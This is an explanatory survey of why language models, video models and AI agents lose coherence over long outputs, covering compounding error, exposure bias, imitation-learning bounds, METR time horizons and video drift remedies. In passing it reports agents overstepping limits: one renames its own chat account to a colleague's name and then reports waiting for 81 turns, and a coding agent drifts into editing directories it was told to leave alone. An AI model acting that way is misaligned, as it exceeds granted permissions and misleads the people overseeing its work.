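# Coherence over long horizons in video models, language models and AI agents: evidence, measurement and use in forecasting

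## What does it mean to stay coherent over a long horizon?

Coherence over a long horizon is an AI system's ability to keep its output consistent, with itself and with the task, as that output gets longer. Language models, video models and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer all work a piece at a time. Each new piece depends on the pieces before it, so an early mistake can spoil much of what follows. The length at which this happens matters to the people who build these systems. It also matters to people who forecast dangerous capabilities, because a system that becomes incoherent after ten minutes is unlikely to carry out a plan that takes a month.

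### Output that becomes input

A language model takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the model is writing a short biography and gives similar probabilities to two birth years, and the software picks 1867 when the right year is 1876. The wrong year is then part of the input, just like the user's question. When the text gets to the subject's age at death, the most probable number may well be the one that fits 1867. The model can later write that the date was wrong, but this process doesn't delete the original error.

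Video models that go beyond a short clip do much the same thing in larger pieces. *Stable Video Infinity* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a photograph of, say, a resting dog, and a list of prompts in which the dog wakes up, perks its ears and wags its tail. The model makes a five-second clip for each prompt, starting each later clip from the last frames of the previous one. If the dog's fur has turned slightly too orange by the end of the first clip, the second clip starts with the same orange tint. Unless the designers also supply the original photograph for each clip, the model has no other record of what the dog looked like.

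An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a command or a message, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input before the next action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent opened the user administration page of the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. As Wang and colleagues remark, no single step here is a familiar model error; the run failed because of how the steps connected.

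The agent's loop differs from the others because it runs through an outside world, which can return corrections such as a failed test or an error message. The agent's mistakes also persist there, so the account stays renamed even if the agent's later reasoning assumes otherwise. A model that is writing a story or extending a video gets back only its own output, unless a user steps in.

### Steps, rollouts and horizons

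A *step* is one unit of output that becomes input to the next. It can be a token, a chunk of video frames, or an agent's action. These units are not interchangeable, and even within one medium the number of steps depends on how the system divides its output. Li and colleagues' longer test videos run for 250 seconds at 16 frames a second, which is 50 steps for a model that generates clip by clip and 4,000 for one that generates frame by frame.

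A *rollout* is a sequence that a model produces from its own earlier outputs. In basic training, by contrast, the model usually practices on correct histories, such as real text or footage. This mismatch between training and use is called *exposure bias*. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies world models, which predict how an environment will change, based on the difference between predicting a single step and producing a rollout. Its framework covers video, software, social settings and science. The lowest level contains systems that predict one step ahead, including those that generate token by token. A model that is very accurate at the next step may still be poor at the fiftieth when its predictions are chained together.

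The *horizon* is the number of dependent steps, or the length of work, that a task or generation requires. The steps must be dependent, so translating a thousand unrelated sentences is a big job with a short horizon, because a mistake in one sentence doesn't affect the others.

The horizon also differs from the length of any particular run. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a run may be long only because the agent kept failing. They doubt that any single count defines a long task. In the run with the renamed account, the agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes to the outside world, and those two changes did the harm. An alternative is to measure a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. The 50% time horizon uses this measure and is the task length at which an agent is predicted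 to succeed half the time.

*Coherence* means that later steps stay consistent with earlier ones and with the goal or scene they belong to. Both conditions are necessary. For 81 turns, the waiting agent consistently acted as if it had asked Alex Turner, but its actions no longer served the task. Similarly, a video that freezes on its first frame contains no contradictions, but it doesn't fulfill a request for a dog wagging its tail. Chu and colleagues call a rollout coherent over a given number of steps if it remains usable for that long. Coherent output can still be false, as in the biography, where an age at death is consistent with the birth year given but wrong because that year is wrong.

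### Task length, context length and memory

People often describe a system as good at "long" tasks without saying what they mean by "long". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, separates three properties that researchers tend to conflate.

A task's horizon is its length, which is the same whichever system attempts it. A model's *context window* is the amount of input, counted in tokens, that it can take in at one time. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and concerns whether information available at one step or session is still available at a later one. That information may be kept word for word in the input, in an outside store from which software can fetch it, or in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

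Task length, context window size and memory across sessions can vary independently. A system with a short context window can work through a very long task if something keeps summarizing the history and discarding the details, though this risks losing details the task needs. Another system can have a very large window but keep nothing from one session to the next. A third may remember for months that a user prefers metric units without ever having worked on a long task.

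The summarizing is done by the *harness*, the software around a model that runs its tools, memory, retries and control loop. An agent's coherence therefore depends on both the model and the harness. When an agent stays on track for longer than its predecessor did, either or both may have improved, and the length alone doesn't show which. There is less of this ambiguity in text generation without a harness, but video systems have a similar one because their coherence also depends on which old frames are fed back to the model.

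This also explains why a bigger context window does not solve the problem by itself. It lets the model see more of the history, but it does not correct errors in that history or ensure that the model uses the relevant part.

### How coherence fails

*Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) describes how small mistakes in a video's early frames come back as input and gradually accumulate. More generally, a *compounding error* is a mistake that makes later mistakes more likely or larger, or that nobody can undo. Ten unrelated typing errors in ten paragraphs add up without compounding. *Drift* is the gradual loss of quality or consistency as a rollout gets longer.

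A model can also lose coherence without making an initial mistake, because earlier material can drop out of its reach. Li and colleagues give an example from one version of their own system, which carries five frames over from each clip to the next. If the main character walks out of the picture, those five frames may not contain the character, and the person who walks back in may be somebody else, even though each clip can look fine on its own. A novel has the same fault if its detective limps in the second chapter and sprints in the twentieth.

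Zhang and Agrawala (2025), in *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation*, call these two problems drifting and forgetting, and argue that the obvious remedies for one worsen the other. A model with stronger memory forgets less, but it also retains its past errors, which then spread faster. Weakening the memory, for instance by masking old frames or adding noise to them, slows the spread of errors but worsens forgetting. The trade-off is not strict, since Zhang and Agrawala also note that better memory prevents some errors from arising. They use "exposure bias" as a synonym for drifting. It seems clearer to use "exposure bias" for the mismatch between training and use, and "drifting" for the decay that the mismatch may cause, because that causal link is itself disputed.

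An agent can also keep working competently while its goal changes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Their example is a coding agent told to change only certain files, which complies at first but gradually starts editing directories it was told to leave alone, though every edit might be good code. Chen and colleagues also distinguish goal drift from a decline in accuracy. Goal drift has no obvious counterpart in video, because a video model can stop matching its prompt but does not pursue a goal that could change.

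In practice these failures overlap. Chen and colleagues describe how a harness that compresses an agent's history can delete a safety rule given at the start of the task, because nothing in the work mentions the rule again until the agent breaks it. The agent has forgotten the rule, but from outside this looks like a change of goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) give an agent the transcript of a weaker agent that has already drifted from its objective, and check whether the second agent returns to the original instructions or continues in the new direction. The shifted goal reaches the second agent as part of its input, just as an old error would. The three labels are therefore a decent description of what went wrong in a given run, but it would be rash to assume that each has a separate mechanism.

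### The shared-bottleneck thesis

The resemblance between these failures has suggested to several people that one weakness limits all of these systems. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) write that "long-horizon tasks have been the Achilles' heel of Deep Learning". They then observe that vision models make impressive images, "yet consistency over long videos remains an unsolved challenge", and turn next to agents that are supposed to take on entire projects. But the introduction only places these problems side by side. The paper's experiment has language models follow a plan they already have and includes no video, so it doesn't show that the problems share a cause.

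In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading artificial general intelligence (AGI) by duration. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t. A one-minute AGI would beat most experts at answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI would beat them at carrying out medium-term plans, such as founding a startup.

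Ngo called coherence over time a major bottleneck for language models because "the longer the episode, the further off the training distribution they go", meaning that they meet situations less like those they trained on. The argument isn't specific to text, and Ngo's forecasts for the end of 2025 listed coherent five-minute films, publishable books of 50,000 words and whole working apps together. Ngo also argued that long tasks are hard because training on them takes more computing power and more real-world time, which leaves less data to learn from. These training shortages could limit a system even if its errors never led to further errors.

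Patel's 2024 interview with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, is sometimes cited as evidence that coherence is a bottleneck. The remark that models "can work coherently for five minutes" is the interviewer's. Schulman said that most training data consisted of single steps, that the models of the day "might just get stuck and get lost", and that training on longer projects would help a lot. He doubted that coherence was the only thing missing, since the models also struggled to think hard about a problem or to pay attention to what people asked of them. He was talking about language models and the agents built on them, so the interview supports the existence of a bottleneck there but not in video models.

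Li and colleagues attribute the decay of long videos to the gap between clean training inputs and error-prone inputs in use, and say that the same gap affects large language models. They liken the artifacts in a long video to the false statements a language model makes when its text runs on too long. They train the video model on its own errors so that it learns to correct them, and suggest, without showing it, that this remedy would carry over to text. The claim of a shared cause is probably the most useful form of the thesis because it can be tested. If it is correct, a remedy that works in one medium should have some effect in the others.

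In addition to a common cause, forecasting requires the lengths over which video, text and agent runs stay coherent to grow in some related way, so that progress in one is evidence about another. Ngo comes closest to assuming this in his list.

The rival view is that these failures look alike but have different causes. Chen and colleagues expect the causes to differ even among agents. When a task fits inside one context window, they expect failures to come from the model making poor use of the information there. When a task outgrows the window, they expect failures because the harness loses information, and when a system carries lessons between tasks, they expect failures from stale or conflicting memories. If they are right, a fix for discolored video frames may do nothing for an agent that has lost its instructions, and a year of fast progress on one problem would be weak evidence about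 the other.

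## Why would small errors compound, and when do they not?

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must be right, and a system gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of completing the task is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Its half-life, the task length at which half of all attempts fail, is 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, the half-life is 693 steps.

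This is a mild kind of compounding, because an error at step 10 doesn't make an error at step 11 more likely. It ruins the attempt only because nothing can undo it. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays at 1%. Real systems can do worse than the formula if one error leads to more, and much better if they can repair their errors.

### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

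When the error rate per step, e = 1 − p, is small, the half-life is about 0.69/e steps, so halving the error rate doubles the half-life. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it moves the half-life from 69 steps to 138. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point and multiplies the half-life by ten. The title of Sinha and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* refers to this effect, in which progress can seem to slow when measured by accuracy per step but still be fast when measured by length.

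By the same arithmetic, a system with a half-life of 693 steps succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 steps, which is discouraging for anyone who needs reliability. A value of p also means little without its unit. For example, a half-life of 69 steps is a few sentences if each step is a token, but a short book if each step is a page.

### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

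The best-known use of the formula is Yann LeCun's argument that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before, are "doomed". In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed that each new token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.

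Some researchers still start from this argument. According to *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), the main structural weakness of these models is that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself" and may spread through the reasoning that follows. But LeCun himself granted in a 2024 interview that independence between errors is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

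The algebra is undisputed, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three conditions for it to describe a real model: the error rate e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Even then, the formula sets no particular limit, because e could be tiny. For example, a model that gets 2,000-token answers right half the time has an e of about 0.035%.

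The assumption about recovery depends on how LeCun defines e, which is the chance of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer that has left that set can't return to it, so under this definition no error can be recovered from. But whether a visible mistake counts as an error depends on which answers the set includes. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic mistake, corrects it two lines later and ends with the right result. If that counts as a correct answer, the mistake never took the text outside the set, and counting visible mistakes will overestimate e.

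The error rate can also differ from one position to the next. The exact formula is then a product of different terms. As the answer gets longer, this product approaches zero if the error rates stay above some fixed floor, but it can stay above zero if they fall fast enough. If e is 1% at the first token and then shrinks with the square of the position (0.25% at the second, 0.11% at the third), an answer of any length is correct about 98% of the time.

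*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why reliability might fall more slowly than exponentially as a text gets longer. Most tokens follow from nearby words and grammar, and they become easier to predict as the text grows. Only a few "key tokens", such as a factual claim or a logical connective, depend on distant context, and these carry most of the risk of error. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens, the chance of getting the whole text right depends mainly on k. When k grows with the logarithm of n, that chance falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. When k stops growing, because a long argument rests on a limited number of decisions, further length does not make the text less reliable.

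Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n. They describe their framework as a synthesis, not a set of fitted curves. The measurements they cite show a fixed share, with about 9% of tokens in natural text depending on distant context. With a fixed share, the decay is still exponential, only slower. If key tokens fail 1% of the time and the others never do, the half-life is about 770 tokens, compared with 69 if every token fails 1% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues also point to majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and keeps the most common answer. This raised accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. They think uniform errors could not explain the gain, but I think such an explanation is easy to find.

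If 37% of attempts are right and the failures scatter over many wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common, so voting helps under LeCun's formula too.

In the discussion of *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* on the forum LessWrong, one participant accepts that a long generated text becomes unlike the training data but denies that it must therefore become incoherent or false. That seems right, so whether it does is a question for experiment. Miranda proposes an experiment but reports no results. It would measure how often a language model paired with a verifier (software that checks each step, such as a proof checker) succeeds at different lengths, and test whether (1 − e)ⁿ or a formula that allows for recovery from errors fits better.

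### Copying an expert

Robotics researchers had already described a more severe version of the problem. Imitation learning uses recordings to train a system to copy an expert, such as a person steering a car. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the learner's total error can grow with the square of the horizon.

Suppose the learner picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert gets into. The recordings contain only those situations. Once the learner veers toward the edge of the road, it is somewhere the expert never went, and it may do the wrong thing at every step from then on. In a run of T steps, a first mistake at step t can make all T − t remaining steps bad. Summing over every possible time for the first mistake gives about εT²/2 bad steps, and the published bound is εT². With ε at 0.01%, that bound allows up to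 1 extra bad step in a run of 100 and up to 100 in a run of 1,000. If errors led to no further errors, the expected numbers would be 0.01 and 0.1.

This is a worst case, but some problems behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. By the paper's formula, a model that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output makes about 29 errors in 100 steps when it has to rely on its own.

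Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Train a new learner on all the data so far, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the data include what the expert would do at the edge of the road. The error rate now applies to the situations the learner itself reaches, so each of the T steps has the same small chance of a mistake, and the total number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T. Li and colleagues use a similar idea when they train a video model on its own errors.

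However, DAgger's method of training a model on its own mistakes is of little use when those mistakes are irreversible. Its guarantee is that the extra loss is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get the car back on course within a few steps, u is small. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run whoever is driving, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

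### When the horizon drops out

Plain copying from recordings, or behavior cloning, is also how language models first learn, with human writers as the expert. If its cost really grew with the square of the horizon, long texts would be in trouble. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the cost need not depend on the horizon at all, under these conditions:

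- The learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Language models train this way.
- The learner's model is able to represent the expert's behavior exactly.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, or at least a longer task does not mean that there is more to learn.
- The total reward for a run has a fixed upper limit, as when a proof is either valid or not, and does not grow with the number of steps.

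The proof by Foster and colleagues bounds the probability that the learner differs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than at each step. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner and the expert then stay in the same situations until they first differ, so the probability of a difference is the same whichever of them is acting. The bound counts the whole run as lost at the first difference, so how badly the learner behaves afterwards doesn't affect it. Training with the logarithmic loss keeps the probability of any difference below a constant divided by the number of demonstrations, regardless of their length.

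In terms of pⁿ, this means the error rate per step, e, is not a fixed property of the learner. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, and under these conditions e falls about as fast as the number of steps rises. The older bound still holds, but it takes e as given, whereas Foster and colleagues take the number of demonstrations as given.

If each step has its own reward, the total reward lost grows in proportion to the horizon. This matches DAgger, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, even one that can consult the expert during training.

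Foster and colleagues also tested the theory by training neural networks to copy other neural networks of the same design. On a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between the learner and the expert it copied did not grow with the horizon. The gap did grow on a language task in which the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They explain that longer strings need a more complex network, so the model had more to learn when the task was longer.

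Writing is probably more like the brackets than like the walking figure. Human authors also differ in what they write next, which weakens the guarantee. With a varied expert, the gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, and when every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon. We also don't know whether a language model can exactly represent the authors it learns from. If it can't, some of the remaining error may grow with the horizon, depending on how one measures the mismatch. The theorem refutes the claim that copying must fail on long tasks, but it doesn't show that language models meet its conditions.

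### What recovery does to the arithmetic

DAgger's condition about getting back on course has a simple counterpart in pⁿ. Suppose that 1% of steps contain a slip but only 5% of slips are fatal, because the system or its surroundings correct the rest. The hazard rate is then 5% of 1%, or 0.05% per step. The half-life rises from 69 steps to about 1,390, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 95%. A system that reaches its half-life will have made about 14 slips by then, so counting slips is a poor way to predict failure. Halving the share of slips that are fatal lowers the hazard rate exactly as much as halving the number of slips.

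In this model, success still decays exponentially, but more slowly. If the system can recover from any slip, success levels off instead. Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula has two states, on track and off track, with some chance at each step of moving from one to the other. If a system on track has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and a system off track has a 20% chance of recovering, the chance of being on track falls to about 95% and stays there however long the run. Length would then hardly matter for a task that only has to be right at the end.

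A slip that isn't fatal can also make later errors more likely. Language models tend to make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, which researchers call self-conditioning. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.05% per step and rises by another 0.05% every 100 steps because unrepaired slips accumulate. The half-life would be about 435 steps, compared with about 1,390 if the rate stayed at 0.05%. Over the first 50 steps, the two systems would be almost impossible to tell apart.

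How often real systems recover from an error depends on the kind of error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) gives reasons to expect that a miscopied number is the easiest to fix, because the correct one is still in the text. A wrong calculation should be harder because the text has no correct result to copy, and a wrong result that the text has already repeated should be hardest, because each repetition looks like evidence for it. In their survey, Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they get outside feedback on what is wrong, such as a test result. This favors agents, which can get such feedback, over a model writing alone.

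Some direct evidence suggests that agents have become better at recovering from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organization METR, reports a manual review of failed runs by two models. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and only 2 of 32 by the later o1. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures came on harder tasks, so the counts are better evidence of how the models failed than of how often they recovered.

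### Does an agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate explains how success rates fall as tasks get longer. On this account, an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a skilled person would take. The 50% time horizon that Kwa and colleagues estimated for each model would then be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

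Ord suggests the mechanism behind pⁿ, in which a long task consists of many subtasks, the agent has to succeed at all of them, and it isn't good at recovering from earlier mistakes. A constant hazard rate would also explain why METR found similar doubling times for 50% and 80% horizons, since halving the rate doubles both horizons.

Ord tested the fit informally, by drawing exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. He judged that they matched about as well as METR's own logistic curves, better for some models and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number where METR's curve has two, and said that a proper statistical comparison had yet to be done. The exponential didn't fit the human results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded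 more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting mistakes, although Ord notes that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

The account predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322), because three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed about 51% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Kwa and colleagues found a larger discrepancy across models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or roughly a fifth as long. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope for the logistic curves that also implies a ratio of a fifth. Some of the difference may come from the choice of curve, since METR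 reads both horizons off a logistic fit, but the gap still needs explaining because it is in the same direction for most models.

### Why the 80% horizon is too short

One possibility is that the hazard really does fall as an agent works. An agent that misunderstands a task may do so early, so one that has lasted an hour without failing may have understood it. The usual model is the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter to the exponential. The hazard is constant when the shape is 1 and falls over time when the shape is below 1. With a shape of 0.7, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about one fifth of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

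In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard on this basis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites Weibull fits to METR's data in which every model had a shape below 1, with most agents near 0.6 and humans at about 0.37. The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a lot of difference far from it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the three curves give the following, with the last two set to match the ratio of one fifth:

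| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Falling hazard (Weibull) | 12 minutes | 9 seconds | 16% |
| Logistic, as METR uses | 12 minutes | 17 seconds | 23% |

Ord reports that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The other possibility is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and six hours on the other half. Averaged over all tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time at about 10 minutes and 50% at about 51 minutes, again a ratio of one fifth. The hazard seems to fall with length only because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Kwa and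 colleagues say that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. They also saw a jump in success rates around the one-minute mark, where one set of tasks ends and another begins.

We can't tell which of these explanations is right from a curve of success against length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced METR's logistic curve exactly if the curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. In one simulation with constant hazards and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard. The same curve is compatible even with a hazard that rises during each task. A rising hazard alone would push the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon above a third, but enough variation in difficulty could more than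 offset that. So the fits that persuaded Ord don't show that the hazard falls as an agent works.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during the task. If every task has a constant hazard, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, then the chance that two separate runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, the matching length is less than double. Zhao applied this test to METR's records, which include tens of thousands of runs, and found no good evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. In the newer release, it pointed to a rising hazard for nine of ten models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been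 timed on.

Even this depends on the assumption that the first half hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a half-hour task. Zhao tested it with chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B tried 100 chains of 24 steps, and the same chains extended to 48 steps, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. In a later experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one, although the calculations were identical. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

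Earlier errors causing later ones can't explain this, because the early steps were the same in both versions. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. So the error rate per step depended on the length of the whole task, which neither pⁿ nor a constant hazard allows for. These were arithmetic exercises, not agent tasks, and nobody has shown that METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start.

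Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate fell back to that of a short chain. This could be because the lists were shorter again or because the model's earlier reasoning was no longer in its input, and the experiment can't separate the two. Restarting this way on a real task would require an intermediate result known to be correct.

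## What goes wrong when a video model generates for longer?

A video model that makes a convincing five-second clip will often go wrong when it generates for a minute. The colors turn garish, the main character changes, or everything stops moving. Video is also useful for testing whether errors compound, because researchers can replace a model's flawed history with a clean one and leave everything else the same, which wasn't possible with Zhao's restarted arithmetic chains.

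### From one chunk to the next

Most video models use diffusion. They learn to remove random noise added to real footage, then make a new clip by starting from pure noise and removing it over several passes. The usual design works on all the frames of a clip at once, which helps them fit together but fixes the length in advance. It also rules out live use, because the model has to generate the whole video before anyone can watch the start (Huang, Li and colleagues, *Self Forcing*, 2025).

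A model can make a longer video by generating it in chunks, starting each one from fresh noise and using the history of earlier chunks as a guide. That history often covers only the last five seconds or so. Most of the studies below use Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, a small open model that natively generates five-second clips at 16 frames a second. It works on compressed frames that each cover about four ordinary ones. A chunk is usually three compressed frames, or 0.75 seconds, so a 50-second video takes about 67 chunks.

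A flaw such as the orange tint on the dog in Li and colleagues' paper carries over into later chunks because the model learned from real footage to match new frames to earlier ones. Each chunk also adds a small error. If these errors tend to go in the same direction, the picture gets steadily worse.

The errors do tend to go in the same direction. In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a model twice on the same half-finished chunk, once with the flawed history that the model had generated and once with a clean history. When they repeated this with different random noise, about 95% of the difference between the two predictions was the same every time. The model could also make clean five-second clips when it generated all the frames at once, so it was capable of good pictures. This is fairly direct evidence that exposure bias causes drift in video, although it doesn't rule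 out other causes.

Video quality can depend on the number of generation steps as well as the length of the video. Huang and colleagues compared models that generate three compressed frames at a time with models that generate one at a time, which need three times as many steps for the same video. With a common training method, generating one frame at a time instead of three lowered the score on VBench, a set of automatic tests of video quality, from 82.95 to 77.24. With their own method, which trains the model on its own output, the score barely changed, from 84.31 to 84.26.

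### What the failures look like

Longer videos commonly lose fine detail, their colors become too strong and their movement dies down, according to *BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025). In one example from Wang and colleagues, a video meant to show a drink being poured is oversaturated within 20 seconds and the glass has disappeared. Their uncorrected model also cut to a different shot an average of 2.8 times per 50-second video. Minecraft footage can end as random noise or a blank, overexposed screen.

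Researchers usually measure drift with software that rates the image quality of single frames. They take the average rating for the first fifth of the video and subtract the average for the whole video. Wang and colleagues' uncorrected model drifted by +11.3 over 50 seconds, so the last four fifths averaged about 14 points lower than the first fifth.

This score can be misleading, because a video that barely moves can still get a good image rating. When Wang and colleagues trained their model further on clean clips, the output became nearly static but its images rated fairly well. Motion scores can also be misleading. Videos that were falling apart scored between 81 and 100 for motion, because the software counted the unstable changes as movement. A low drift score is therefore a good sign only if the video also has a plausible amount of motion and still shows what it should.

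### How much history to keep

Zhang and Agrawala's FramePack, the 2025 system behind their distinction between drifting and forgetting, is designed to keep a long history in an input that stays about the same size however long the video gets. It does this by compressing old frames more heavily than recent ones. It can also generate frames out of order, generating the end of a section before the middle. The middle frames then lead to an end that wasn't itself generated through the whole chain of steps.

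Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off using 16 prompts and a model that another group had trained. With a rolling five-second history, drift over 50 seconds was +11.1. When the model kept everything it had generated, drift rose to +16.3, but cuts per video fell from 1.9 to 1.0 and the ending looked more like the opening. The longer memory helped the model stay in the same scene but also carried more errors forward. Each drift figure has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

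Keeping the opening frames permanently, alongside the most recent ones, worked better. This reduced drift to +5.3 when the opening frames took up half the window. This makes sense because the opening frames have been through the fewest steps and have the fewest errors. But keeping them also makes the end of the video more like the beginning. The similarity score between the first and last fifths of the video rose from 0.25 to 0.66.

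History guidance, which makes a model follow its history more closely, degrades long videos. Po and colleagues found that it doubled drift, from 7.3 to 14.6. In Wang and colleagues' tests, drift rose from +11.3 to +20.6 and almost all motion disappeared.

Which past frames a video model keeps may matter more than how many. In *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had their model pick the most relevant past frames for each part of a new frame. It mostly picked the first frames and the latest ones. When the model could use only one past frame for each part, a fish kept its appearance better if the model chose that frame than if it always used the latest. But visual quality in the last third of a 15-second video was lower when the model chose 5 frames out of 20 (61.0) than when it used the whole history (64.0).

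### Training a model to cope with its own errors

Another approach is to accept that the history will contain errors and change how the model responds to them. Diffusion Forcing, a training method from 2024, adds a different random amount of noise to each frame, including those used as history, so the model learns to generate video from a partly obscured history. Designers can then add a little noise to the history during generation too, to try to hide small errors.

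The added noise doesn't seem to help much over long videos. Po and colleagues measured a drift of 7.3 without it and 12.3 with it. Wang and colleagues got +11.3 and +12.1, a difference within the margin of error. Their 95% result suggests that this is because random noise teaches a model to ignore random errors, but most of the error that comes from a generated history is not random.

Self Forcing (Huang and colleagues) trains a video model by having it generate whole short videos, building each chunk from its own earlier ones, as it will in use. Training compares the finished videos with real ones, or with a larger model's output, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. This would normally be very slow, so the model removes the noise from each chunk in only four passes and learns from one pass at a time. Training took about an hour and a half on 64 high-end chips.

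Self Forcing's benefit fades once a video gets much longer than those in training, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. When Guo and colleagues scored 15-second videos in three equal parts, its visual quality fell from 67.1 in the first part to 66.2 in the second and 63.0 in the third. Po and colleagues also found that its later frames became almost static. But Wang and colleagues found that its scenes moved further from where they started than those of other low-drift systems, so the loss of motion may depend on the prompts.

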